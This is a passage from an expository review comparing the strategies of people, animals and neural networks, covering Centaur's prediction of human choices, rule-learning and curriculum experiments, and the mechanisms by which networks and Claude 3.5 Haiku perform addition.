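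Some of these tests provide stronger evidence than others. A reader could often work out the task from a transcript without instructions, because it still shows what the person saw and won. The instruction to output J is ambiguous, because the rest of the transcript shows that the person does not always press J, so a good predictor of that person should ignore the instruction. The tests with only the choices are harder to dismiss, because no task remains. Even so, Centaur did significantly worse with every alteration than with the full text, so it must use the context to some extent.

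Centaur's developers do not seem to have answered these criticisms directly, and they had not replied to questions about Liu and Ding's study when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* In that article, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that the study had not refuted the broader programme but had shifted the burden of proof. The developers' later evidence concerns generalisation. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a dataset 3.5 times as large as Psych-101. On Psych-201 tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This makes it less likely that Centaur only memorised its training experiments, but habits such as repeating a choice could also carry over to new experiments.

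### Letting Centaur make its own choices

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person for a whole session. Suppose someone plays two slot machines 100 times and switches once, from the first to the second, after the payouts reverse. A rule that ignores the payouts and repeats the last choice with probability 0.99 correctly predicts 98 of the 99 later choices and gives the person's choices a typical probability of about 94%. But if the rule played the game itself, it would switch only by chance, whether or not the payouts had reversed.

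Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran this kind of test by feeding Centaur's own choices back into the text. In a task whose payouts reversed halfway through, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the wrong machine to the end. Llama predicted choices less well than Centaur but adapted more convincingly when it played. A simple learning model, not people, had generated the choices they predicted in this task.

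Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on a task in which people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues, however, had reported that in the same task Centaur won about as many points as people (54.1 versus 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. They had looked at total reward and a fitted measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often Centaur chose the better machine as the round went on. Centaur can evidently match people on some summaries of their behaviour but miss the effect that the experiment was designed to reveal.

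Centaur made far more errors than people on a card-sorting test outside its training data, both by keeping to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. Namazova and colleagues conclude that it cannot yet stand in for human participants. But *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used it that way in 50 experiments, each with 25 simulated participants, and reports that theories developed from such data can generalise to people.

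### Smaller models and a wider test

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion weights on the human choices in Psych-101. Size hardly mattered for new participants in experiments the models had seen in training. A model with 0.6 billion weights matched a reproduction of Centaur when given enough additional trainable weights. On 18 new experiments, the larger models did clearly better, but only three of the fourteen beat the best model without this training. Training on human choices transferred to new experiments much less reliably than the results on new participants would suggest.

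Oh and Gobet also extended the removal tests to 27 experiments, using eight of their models. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

$$R = \frac{\text{loss from guessing} - \text{loss with altered text}}{\text{loss from guessing} - \text{loss with full text}}$$

Loss here is the negative log-likelihood. With two options, guessing gives a loss of 0.69. If a model has a loss of 0.44 with the full text and 0.50 with the altered text, then $R$ is 0.19 / 0.25, or about 0.76. A negative value means the model does worse than guessing.

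| Text given to the model | Average $R$ |
|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Details of stimuli and feedback replaced by phrases such as "some points" | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

Oh and Gobet found, as Liu and Ding had, that removing the instructions reduces accuracy only slightly. But the models failed when their input omitted what the person had seen and won, so past choices cannot explain the models' accuracy across most experiments. Xie and Zhu's finding did hold on the two sequential tasks they had examined.

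The models had never trained on text with placeholders, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar format, and a model trained on choices alone might do better. A separate test avoids that problem by changing only the order of the trials. It showed that the models had apparently learned when order matters. Shuffling the earlier trials barely changed their predictions when people had judged unrelated sets of three objects, but did change them when each offer of money now or later had depended on the previous answer.

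Oh and Gobet do not take this as evidence of human-like mechanisms. They propose using the models to estimate a noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any theory could reach given how variable people are. The estimate applies only to the kinds of experiment in the training data.

### Practice at recombining known parts

Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that minds have this ability, called systematic compositionality, because they manipulate symbols according to rules. They also argued that the design of neural networks at the time did not guarantee this ability. Later networks often failed to recombine familiar parts even after training on perfectly systematic data.

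In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni showed that suitable practice could help neural networks interpret new combinations of words. They first taught people invented words that stood for coloured circles or for operations on them. For example, if "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. After seeing a few examples, people had to interpret new combinations. They gave the answer the rules required about 80% of the time, and many of their mistakes followed a pattern, such as treating every word as a single circle.

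Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on a long series of similar problems, each with new meanings for the words. Memorising these meanings did not help with the next problem, so the network had to learn to work out meanings from a few examples, which is a form of metalearning. Once its weights were fixed, the network was about as accurate as people on new problems and made similar kinds of mistakes.

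The network's accuracy shows that a network can learn to recombine parts without built-in symbolic rules. Its human-like mistakes are weaker evidence that it shares a strategy with people, because Lake and Baroni deliberately put such errors into some of the training answers. The network also failed benchmark tests that needed longer answers than it was trained on, so it had not learned fully general rules.

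Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, argue from such results that if networks can recombine parts, learn quickly and produce new sentences, these abilities no longer show that human thought consists of symbolic processing. In their view, symbols may still describe the problem being solved (Marr's computational level), since the networks learned from data generated by symbolic systems such as grammars. Networks may better describe how people solve it (the algorithmic level). People often depart from strict rules, and they say that networks trained by metalearning capture the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do. They leave open whether such a network carries out symbolic operations internally, which only a study of its workings could settle.

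### Why matching responses leaves the strategy open

Training on human responses narrows the range of strategies a network might learn, but not to a single one. Suppose 70% of people choose a safe bet over a gamble. A network gets the best possible score on that choice by giving the safe bet a probability of 0.7, however it calculates that number. Perhaps 70% of people always play safe and the rest always gamble, or perhaps everyone plays safe 70% of the time. A second choice by the same people distinguishes these cases, because those who played safe the first time have a 100% chance of doing so again in the first case and a 70% chance in the second. Longer records rule out more possibilities, but many procedures can still produce the same complete set of responses, just as Quicksort and Mergesort produce the same sorted lists.

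Breaking a task into parts can reveal differences that an overall score hides. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) asked people and language models to find which of four buttons lit up red 90% of the time, when the other three did so 50% of the time. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then answered. People succeeded in about 61% of games, and the best models did about as well. Several models drew conclusions from the evidence as well as people or better, but every model was worse than people at choosing which button to press. Finding this difference didn't require looking inside the models, but it did require a task that separated gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion.

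The network's task may also differ from the human one. In a Go/No-Go experiment, people must respond to one signal and hold back for another. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out that Centaur reads a written version of such experiments, which researchers could in principle give to people but normally don't. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. Like the chess network that imitated hurried players' blunders, Centaur could learn the effects of those limits without working under them.

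Da Pelo and colleagues propose scoring models partly by how many of a cognitive theory's mechanisms they contain. This tests more than behaviour, but a researcher must first choose the theory, and how informative the score is depends on that choice.

Researchers can also use Centaur to improve theories that describe an explicit strategy. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. They used a reasoning model to generate the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur still predicted the choices better than this rule, so the researchers examined the choices that only Centaur predicted correctly. In those cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The team replaced the strict rule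 with a weighted average of the two considerations. On a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the score improved from 181.7 to 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. The resulting model is an explicit procedure that researchers can test in new experiments, though another procedure might fit the same choices equally well.

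## People, animals and networks trained on the same task

Centaur learned to predict what people do in an experiment, not to take part in one. Researchers can make a closer comparison by giving two kinds of learner the same examples and feedback. If the learners still develop different strategies, the cause must be the learners themselves, their earlier experience, or how the training went.

### Rats and people

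In *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans*, Schnell and colleagues (2023) trained 11 rats and 45 people to pick one of two computer-drawn objects. The target was a concave shape with three spheres attached in a level row. The other object was convex, with its spheres along a diagonal. The rats touched a screen to earn sugar pellets, across 1,115 daily sessions in total, and the people pressed keys on their own computers. Both species then looked for the target in 287 new pairs, which showed the objects rotated, resized, moved or lit from another side. The rats' rewards on these pairs were random and the people got no feedback, so neither could learn from them.

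People chose correctly 94% of the time and rats 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both had therefore learned something that carried over to new images, but they found different pairs difficult. Their accuracy across pairs correlated at 0.18, while the maximum possible given the noise in the data was about 0.60. The rats' accuracy depended partly on brightness (a correlation of 0.39), and people's hardly did (−0.12). In the original training pair the target was darker as well as concave, so a rat could earn pellets by choosing the darker object, much as a classifier can identify cows by detecting grass. Brightness was only part of the rats' strategy, because they still beat chance on training images that removed or reversed the brightness difference.

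Schnell and colleagues chose some of the test pairs using AlexNet, an image network whose early layers respond to simple local patterns and later layers to more complex ones. They trained a simple classifier on each layer's activity, then picked 49 pairs that the classifiers could solve from the late layers but not the early ones, and 49 with the reverse pattern. Rats scored 56.5% on the late-layer pairs and 64.8% on the early-layer pairs, whereas people did better on the late-layer pairs. The rats apparently relied on simpler features, but AlexNet gives only a rough idea of which ones, since all its layers together accounted for 10% of the variation in the rats' accuracy across pairs and 25% of the variation in people's.

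Rats also see less sharply than people, and the editors of eLife, which published the study, considered it unclear how much of the difference this explains. Schnell and colleagues had tried to compensate by briefly flashing the objects to either side of where people were looking. Earlier work had found that people see no more sharply than rats under such conditions. No display can remove the years of experience with objects that people brought to the task.

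### Monkeys, people and networks on a memory task

In 2016, Wittig and colleagues compared monkeys and people on a task called Match-First, in which the subject sees a sequence of pictures and reports whether the last matches the first. The two species often did about equally well but made different errors. In sequences of four, the last picture sometimes matched the second or third instead of the first. People wrongly reported a match about equally often in both cases, while monkeys did so more often when the picture had come second. The monkeys seemed to use a recency strategy, judging how long ago they had last seen the picture.

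Tsuda, Richmond and Sejnowski (2023), in *Exploring strategy differences between humans and monkeys with recurrent neural networks*, rewarded networks for correct answers on the same task. The networks began by answering at random. After 20,000 trials, networks with 25 units were right 78% of the time and made the monkeys' pattern of errors. After 50,000 trials they made few errors, spread evenly like people's. Monkeys and people may therefore be at different points on the same path. (Some versions of the task showed no clear recency-like stage, which Tsuda and colleagues attribute partly to testing the networks too rarely during training.)

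The partly trained networks were not using recency, however. Their inputs coded the pictures as the numbers 1 to 5. In the errors where picture 1 came second and last, picture 2 came first 68% of the time and picture 5 came first 0.3% of the time. A network that judged only elapsed time would ignore which other pictures appeared, so each of the other four would have come first in 25% of these errors.

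The errors came from how the networks stored a sequence. A network's activity is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The first picture shifts this point in one direction and the second picture shifts it in another. After 20,000 trials these directions were only 38.5 degrees apart on average. To see why that matters, suppose that they coincide, and that the point's position is ten times the first picture's number plus twice the second's:

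- Sequences that start with picture 1 lie between 14 and 20.
- Sequences that start with picture 2 lie at 22 if picture 1 comes second, and at 26 to 30 if picture 3, 4 or 5 does.

A network that stores positions imprecisely will most often confuse the sequence at 22 with those that started with picture 1. If the last picture is also 1, it reports a false match. It therefore makes more errors when picture 1 came second than when it came third, although nothing in the network measures time. The same arithmetic gives no such bias for picture 3. Sequences that start with picture 3 lie between 32 and 40, and their nearest neighbours are 2-5 at 30 and 4-1 at 42, neither of which has picture 3 second. The networks showed the bias for pictures 1 and 5 but not for 2, 3 and 4. With further training, the two directions moved to 61.5 degrees apart, the groups separated, and the bias disappeared.

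Networks that received the pictures as unrelated codes showed the bias too. Each network's errors were uneven in their own way, but averaged over ten networks they looked even, as they would under a true recency strategy. An average over several monkeys could hide uneven errors in the same way. Tsuda and colleagues propose checking whether monkeys' errors depend on the other pictures. Until someone does, their explanation of the monkeys' behaviour remains a hypothesis.

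They also tried rewarding false matches, giving more reward when the picture had come second than when it had come third, but still less than for a correct match. The errors stayed uneven, and the networks learned the correct strategy sooner. Rewarding an inferior strategy can apparently speed up learning of the best one, as long as the best one still earns the most reward.

Other research with monkeys gives some support to the idea of a shared path. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (2024) describes two monkeys that showed no sign of using different strategies in their performance on a rule-based task. Recordings from their prefrontal cortex differed strikingly, and reanalysis of their behaviour then revealed differences in reaction time. In networks trained on the task, the corresponding strategies were associated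 with different amounts of training. Practice may not explain every difference, though. Goudar, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing rapid rule-learning strategies in humans and monkeys*, found that even well-trained monkeys took three times as long as people to infer a changing rule in a version of a card-sorting test. Experimenters can also explain a task to people in words, while monkeys need months of preparation.

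### Learning a second task

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, studied how learning a second task affects knowledge of the first. They had 305 people learn where six fictional plants grow on a circular planet in summer and in winter. The winter location was always a fixed angle from the summer one, such as 120 degrees clockwise. Participants then learned the locations of six new plants, for which the angle was the same or differed by 30 or 180 degrees. Finally, they returned to the first six plants, without feedback on the winter locations. Each participant was paired with a neural network that received the same trials in the same order.

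The networks carried the first angle over to the new plants, which helped when the second angle was the same or similar. But after learning a similar angle, they also applied it to the first plants, so they had lost the original rule. Networks that learned the opposite angle started the second task badly but kept the first rule. When the angles were similar, a network's internal activity represented both sets of plants in the same two-dimensional plane, so new learning overwrote old. When they were opposite, the network formed a second plane perpendicular to the first, which preserved the original rule.

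People followed the same pattern in an initial sample and a replication. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* (2025) also found interference in human brains and a network when two tasks had similar but not identical dimensions.

The human averages combined two groups. Among people whose two angles differed by 30 degrees, 47.5% applied the second angle when they returned to the first plants. Holton and colleagues call these people "lumpers" and those who went back to the first angle "splitters". Lumpers were better at inferring a plant's winter location when they had never received winter feedback on that plant. Splitters were better at remembering individual summer locations and at recalling whether they had first seen a plant early or halfway through (90% correct, compared with 76% for lumpers).

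Holton and colleagues reproduced both profiles by changing only the size of the networks' starting weights. Networks with small starting weights behaved like lumpers and always applied the second angle on their return. Networks with large starting weights applied it only 20% of the time, but they scored 0.59 on the plant without winter feedback, while the others scored 0.94 (random guessing would average 0.5, and a perfect score is 1). Both kinds of network had the same examples, objective and architecture, and both learned both tasks, so the difference would not have shown in their final training scores. The cause of the difference between the two groups of people is unknown. The study recorded no brain activity, and Holton and colleagues note that the size of a network's starting weights has no direct biological counterpart.

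### Rules, exceptions and the order of examples

Teachers often present a rule before its exceptions. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, tested whether this order changes the strategy that people and networks learn. In the first experiment, 207 people sorted cartoon bugs into good and bad. The bugs varied in wing shape, body pattern and antennae, with two versions of each, so there were eight different bugs. One feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six of them, and the other two were exceptions.

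Training consisted of five blocks of 48 trials, with feedback after each answer. Everyone saw 60 exception trials in total, but their timing varied. The number per block rose from 0 to 24 in steps of six in the simple-to-complex order, fell from 24 to 0 in the complex-to-simple order, and stayed at 12 in the control condition. A test without feedback followed. Rubruck and colleagues also trained one small network per person on that person's exact sequence of trials.

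They identified strategies by comparing each learner's answers in a block with nine fixed policies. These included the rule alone, the rule with its exceptions, rules based on the wrong feature, and always giving the same answer. Each policy could have a lapse rate, the share of trials on which the learner departs from it. The score for a policy is

$$-2\ln L + \ln N$$

where $L$ is the probability of the learner's answers under that policy and $N$ is the number of trials. The lowest score wins. Random responding was a tenth candidate, with no $\ln N$ penalty, so an unclear block counted as random.

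Suppose someone's answers in a control block match the rule alone on 42 of 48 trials and the rule with exceptions on 34. The rule alone has the lowest score, at 40.0, compared with 61.8 for the rule with exceptions and 66.5 for random responding, so this person counts as following the rule alone. The analysis leaves out blocks without exceptions because they cannot distinguish the rule alone from the rule with exceptions.

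| Order | Rule and exceptions at test: people | Networks | Rule alone at test: people | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple to complex | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Control | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Complex to simple | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

The order of examples affected people and networks in the same direction. In the control condition, both also began by applying the rule to everything, which pushed their accuracy on exceptions below 50%. Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and lapse rate to match human accuracy, which explains part of the resemblance. The benefit of the simple-to-complex order depends less on these settings, since it appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations of learning rate and noise that they tried.

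The simple-to-complex order made people more accurate on both ordinary bugs and exceptions, whereas networks gained 7.1 percentage points on exceptions and lost 2.4 on ordinary bugs. The loss disappeared when Rubruck and colleagues gave every network one more block with the control mixture, so it came from the large number of exceptions just before the test. The networks' gain on exceptions shrank but remained. People had no extra block, so some of their gain could also reflect what they had seen last.

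### Why the order matters

Rubruck and colleagues argue that a learner who has settled on a simple rule stops representing the other features, and that the gradual introduction of exceptions helps to restore them. In a network, a feature that produces almost no activity also produces only tiny adjustments to the weights, so the network is slow to relearn it. They measured how many dimensions a network's activity occupied with the participation ratio,

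$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If all the variance lies along one direction the ratio is 1, and if it divides equally between two the ratio is 2. Networks trained from simple to complex finished at 2.37, compared with 2.27 for the controls. That difference is small, but across all the networks a higher ratio went with better accuracy on exceptions (a correlation of 0.70).

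If this account is right, the order should matter more to learners who have more to unlearn. In a second experiment, 1,027 people sorted different bugs, using either one feature or a combination of two, before learning the rule-and-exception task. The simple-to-complex order raised the share using the full strategy in the last block from 41.7% to 78.8% among those who had practised with one feature, and from 51.4% to 73.4% among those who had practised with two. In networks, the same order improved performance on exceptions by 5.1 points after one-feature practice and 1.8 points after two-feature practice.

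A control experiment supports only part of the explanation. When Rubruck and colleagues froze the networks' hidden layer, so that only the output weights could learn, earlier practice no longer affected the size of the gain, so practice seems to act through changes in the hidden layer. But the frozen networks still gained about 11 points from the simple-to-complex order, more than the trainable ones did. Restoring lost dimensions cannot explain this gain, because the frozen networks' hidden activity could not change. The evidence in people is also indirect, since it comes from response times, not brain recordings.

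### Training mice in stages

Bowler, Azhar and colleagues at the University of Utah (2025), in *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics*, used networks to predict how preparatory training would affect mice. A mouse smelled an odour twice, for 2 seconds (short) or 5 seconds (long) each time. It had to lick a spout after the second odour if the durations differed, and hold back if both were short. Before the full task, mice normally train on both short-long and long-short trials, but Bowler and colleagues gave one group only short-long trials.

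Networks prepared in this way learned to respond after any long odour, and so did the mice. This strategy was right 75% of the time, because half the trials in the full task were short-short and a quarter were short-long. It failed on every long-short trial because the mouse licked too early. These mice did not find the better strategy in the eight days that Bowler and colleagues followed them, though most normally prepared mice master the task in that time.

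In networks prepared with both kinds of trial, activity followed a loop that tracked elapsed time in much the same way for every kind of trial. Networks with no preparation, or only short-long trials, lacked this loop and drifted towards a response whenever the odour was on. The mice showed a related difference in recordings from the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in timing. A decoder trained to read elapsed time from one kind of trial worked better on other kinds in the normally prepared mice.

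Even the successful learners had not learned the rule the task's designers intended. The well-prepared networks also responded to two long odours, to two of medium length, and to a single odour lasting 10 seconds. Bowler and colleagues then tested all three on well-trained mice, and the mice licked each time. A learner that compared the two durations would not have responded when they were equal. When networks and mice respond alike on unfamiliar trials such as these, it is stronger evidence of a shared strategy than equal scores on the original task.

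The Utah study shows that practising part of a task can be poor preparation for the whole. It isolates the effect of order less well than the bug experiment does, because preparation also changed how many trials of each kind a learner received.

### How far small tasks generalise

In these experiments, the task limited which strategies would succeed, but starting weights, the amount of training and earlier experience affected which one a learner used. A researcher who compares a person with a trained network only once can therefore mistake a stage of learning for a lasting difference. Similar behaviour also does not prove a shared cause. People and animals have memory systems that these networks lack, and Griffiths's argument from human limits is another reason to expect differences that small networks would not show.

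Large AI systems learn from far more varied data, and developers usually present it in random order. Rubruck and colleagues note that ordering the examples often helps standard networks only slightly or not at all. The benefit they found may therefore depend on features of their task, such as rare exceptions, noisy activity and few trials. Holton and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to deeper, nonlinear networks.

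The tasks' simplicity may also exaggerate how much the learner and the order of examples matter. With eight bugs or five pictures, a learner can succeed in several ways, and small differences in its history can determine which one it uses. If the contravariance principle is right, those differences should matter less on harder tasks.

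## How trained networks add numbers

Addition is also a small task, but schools teach a standard procedure for it, so researchers can check whether a network has learned that procedure or a different one. To add 36 and 59, a pupil adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds it to 3 and 5 to get 9 tens. A network trained only to give correct sums could learn this procedure, memorise the answers, or use a method that schools don't teach.

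### Adding around a clock

Researchers best understand how networks do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). A person might add the numbers to get 14 and then subtract 12. Many small networks instead learn to treat each number as a point on a circle. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) described how one kind of small transformer uses such circles to add. Zhong, Liu and colleagues named that method the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) and found a second one, which they called Pizza.

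Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle. With a modulus of 12, neighbouring numbers are 30 degrees apart, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180 degrees. As coordinates, 8 is (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 is (−1, 0).

The **Clock** algorithm adds the two angles. The total of 420 degrees is a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. Because the network holds coordinates and not angles, it needs identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$, which multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. It then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score and picks the highest:

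$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add and $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers.

The **Pizza** algorithm averages the two points. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees again. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which slice of the disc contains the midpoint. These slices give the algorithm its name.

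Doubling an angle exactly would also require multiplication, but absolute values come close. If the midpoint is $(x, y)$, the network can compute the new coordinates

$$|x| - |y| \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

For 8 + 6 these are 0.32 and 0.61, a point at about 63 degrees. The nearest number is 2, at 60 degrees. (Trained networks use a more complicated version of this calculation.) Absolute values are easy for ReLU units, since one unit can pass on the positive part of $x$ and another the positive part of $-x$. The resulting scores are approximately

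$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It causes trouble when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre itself. For example, 10 and 4 have the same midpoint as 11 and 5, so the midpoint can't distinguish the two problems, although their answers are 2 and 4.

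| Candidate answer | Clock, 8 + 6 | Pizza, 8 + 6 | Clock, 10 + 4 | Pizza, 10 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −0.87 | −1 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, so no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause almost the same trouble. Their Pizza network compensated by using several circles at once, each with a different angle between neighbouring numbers, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle was usually closer together on another. The network solved 32.8% of problems with only one circle left in place and 91.4% with three.

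### What switches a network from one to the other

The Clock and Pizza networks both solved every test problem, so Zhong and colleagues could not distinguish them by accuracy and used two other measures.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly an answer's score responds to small changes in the network's representations of the two numbers. The Pizza algorithm begins by averaging the two representations, so a small change to either has the same effect. The Clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. Gradient symmetricity was 0.99 in the Pizza network and 0.33 in the Clock network, where 1 would mean identical effects.

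The other measure uses Pizza's weakness. If a network averages points, its score for the correct answer should depend on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle. Zhong and colleagues computed

$$q = \frac{\text{average spread of correct-answer scores among problems with the same } a-b}{\text{spread of correct-answer scores across all problems}}$$

A value near 0 means that the difference between the numbers explains nearly all the variation, as expected for the Pizza algorithm. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85.

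The two networks had learned from the same kind of problem but differed in their attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions in its input. Ordinary attention multiplies the information from each position by a weight that itself depends on the input, which gives the network a way to multiply one number by another. In the Pizza network, Zhong and colleagues had fixed all these weights at the same value. They then trained many networks with something in between,

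$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha) J$$

where $M$ holds the ordinary attention weights, $J$ sets every weight to 1, and $\alpha$ is the attention rate. Networks with a low attention rate learned Pizza and those with a high rate learned Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate before they switched to Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network makes its other layers more capable but does less for its attention. Some networks near the boundary may use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

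The training problems, the objective and the evaluation criterion were the same across these experiments, so the architecture determined which of the two strategies a network learned. A developer who kept only the networks with perfect test scores would have kept both kinds. The task ruled out strategies that give wrong answers but left more than one correct strategy, as the contravariance principle would allow for such an easy task.

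Clock and Pizza are not the only possibilities either. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged their numbers in clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks for later work to analyze.

### Are Clock and Pizza the same algorithm?

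*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both are versions of one more abstract procedure. This procedure is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one solve a problem with a large modulus by solving it with several smaller ones. In the earlier example, 8 + 6 (mod 12), dividing the sum by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing the sum by 4 also leaves 2, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10. The answer is 2, the only number in both lists.

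A network can do something similar with waves. With a modulus of 12, a unit whose response repeats every three numbers can respond equally to 2, 5, 8 and 11 and less to the others. When the modulus is a prime number such as 59, no wave picks out an exact group. A unit instead responds most strongly to one answer and more weakly to that answer's neighbours on its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each unit responds strongly to several candidate answers, but when many units' responses are added together, one answer has clearly the highest total.

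The paper's evidence covers networks of one to four layers, including both the Clock and Pizza designs. Across a wide range of training settings, the networks still answered perfectly when fitted sine waves replaced their units' activity. The deeper layers of transformers required more complicated combinations of waves. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, networks of every design tended to use waves that pick out exact groups. The number of different frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the paper's theory predicts.

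This doesn't refute Zhong and colleagues, because the two papers describe the networks at different levels of detail. Similarly, Quicksort and Mergesort are different algorithms, but both can be described as splitting a list and sorting the parts. At the coarser level, the task seems to have led different architectures to the same strategy, while at the finer level, the architecture determined which of two strategies the network learned. The finer description also helps predict mistakes. When only one circle was left, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for pairs at certain distances, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on distance. The network does not carry digits under either description.

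McCracken and colleagues also found that the number of frequencies a network learns depends on its architecture, which their theory does not explain. Networks with one hidden layer and a fixed code for each number learned a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus, or nearly 30 for a modulus of 59. Adding a layer, or letting the network learn its own code for each number, reduced the number of frequencies to a handful.

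### How the circles form during training

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced how a network settles on particular circles. They trained a two-layer network with 512 units and no attention to add modulo 23. Each unit's random starting weights mix all 11 possible frequencies, but by the end of training each unit uses only one.

He et al. show that the frequencies compete within each unit. All of them grow, at rates that depend on their current size and on how well the wave in the unit's input weights lines up with the wave in its output weights. A frequency that starts large and well aligned grows faster and faster until it dominates, so the random starting weights determine which frequency each unit ends up with.

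One unit on its own is unreliable, because it also raises the scores of some wrong answers. Different units raise different wrong answers, however, so most of these errors cancel when the network adds up their votes. In an idealised version of the network, with evenly spread units, the score of candidate $j$ when adding two different numbers $x$ and $y$ is proportional to

$$-1 + \frac{p}{2}[j = x+y] + \frac{p}{4}[j = 2x] + \frac{p}{4}[j = 2y]$$

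where $p$ is the modulus and each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true (mod $p$) and 0 otherwise. For 8 + 6 with a modulus of 23, the correct answer 14 scores 10.5. The answers 16 and 12, which are twice 8 and twice 6, score 4.75, and everything else scores −1. The correct answer wins, but the network never completely removes the two false peaks.

The proofs assume small starting weights and units that square their input, but the main experiments used ReLU units. To check that this difference matters little, He and colleagues replaced the ReLU function after training. The network stayed 100% accurate with squares or absolute values but fell to 3.6% with cubes, which fits the Pizza algorithm's reliance on absolute values.

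They also studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it can solve new ones. They trained a network on three quarters of the problems and used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. The network fitted the training problems using a messy mixture of frequencies. It could also solve their mirror images, such as 6 + 8 after training on 8 + 6, but it failed on pairs of numbers it had not seen in either order. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies from each unit, and accuracy on new problems rose towards 100%. Both the messy and the clean solution gave the right answers in training, and weight decay moved the network from one to the other. A setting with no obvious connection to arithmetic can therefore change how a network does arithmetic.

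### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Language models learn to add from text that is mostly about other things. The best-known trace of how a model adds comes from Anthropic's study of its own Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to addition and other tasks.

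Single units have several roles, so the Anthropic researchers trained a second network to reproduce the output of Haiku's main processing layers using 30 million features. Only a few hundred of these features are active at any point in a text. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a number that ends in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They treated the resulting chain as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the corresponding activity in Haiku itself.

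For 36 + 59, they found two main paths that run side by side:

- A rough path combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and produces a sum near 92.
- A last-digit path combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and produces a sum ending in 5.

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough path only has to be accurate to within about 5, because the last-digit path supplies the exact last digit. No carrying is needed, since the rough path already estimates the whole sum. In the more detailed trace, the rough path divides into a low-precision path and a moderate-precision one. Haiku's strategy overlaps with the school procedure in that Haiku has in effect memorised the table of one-digit sums.

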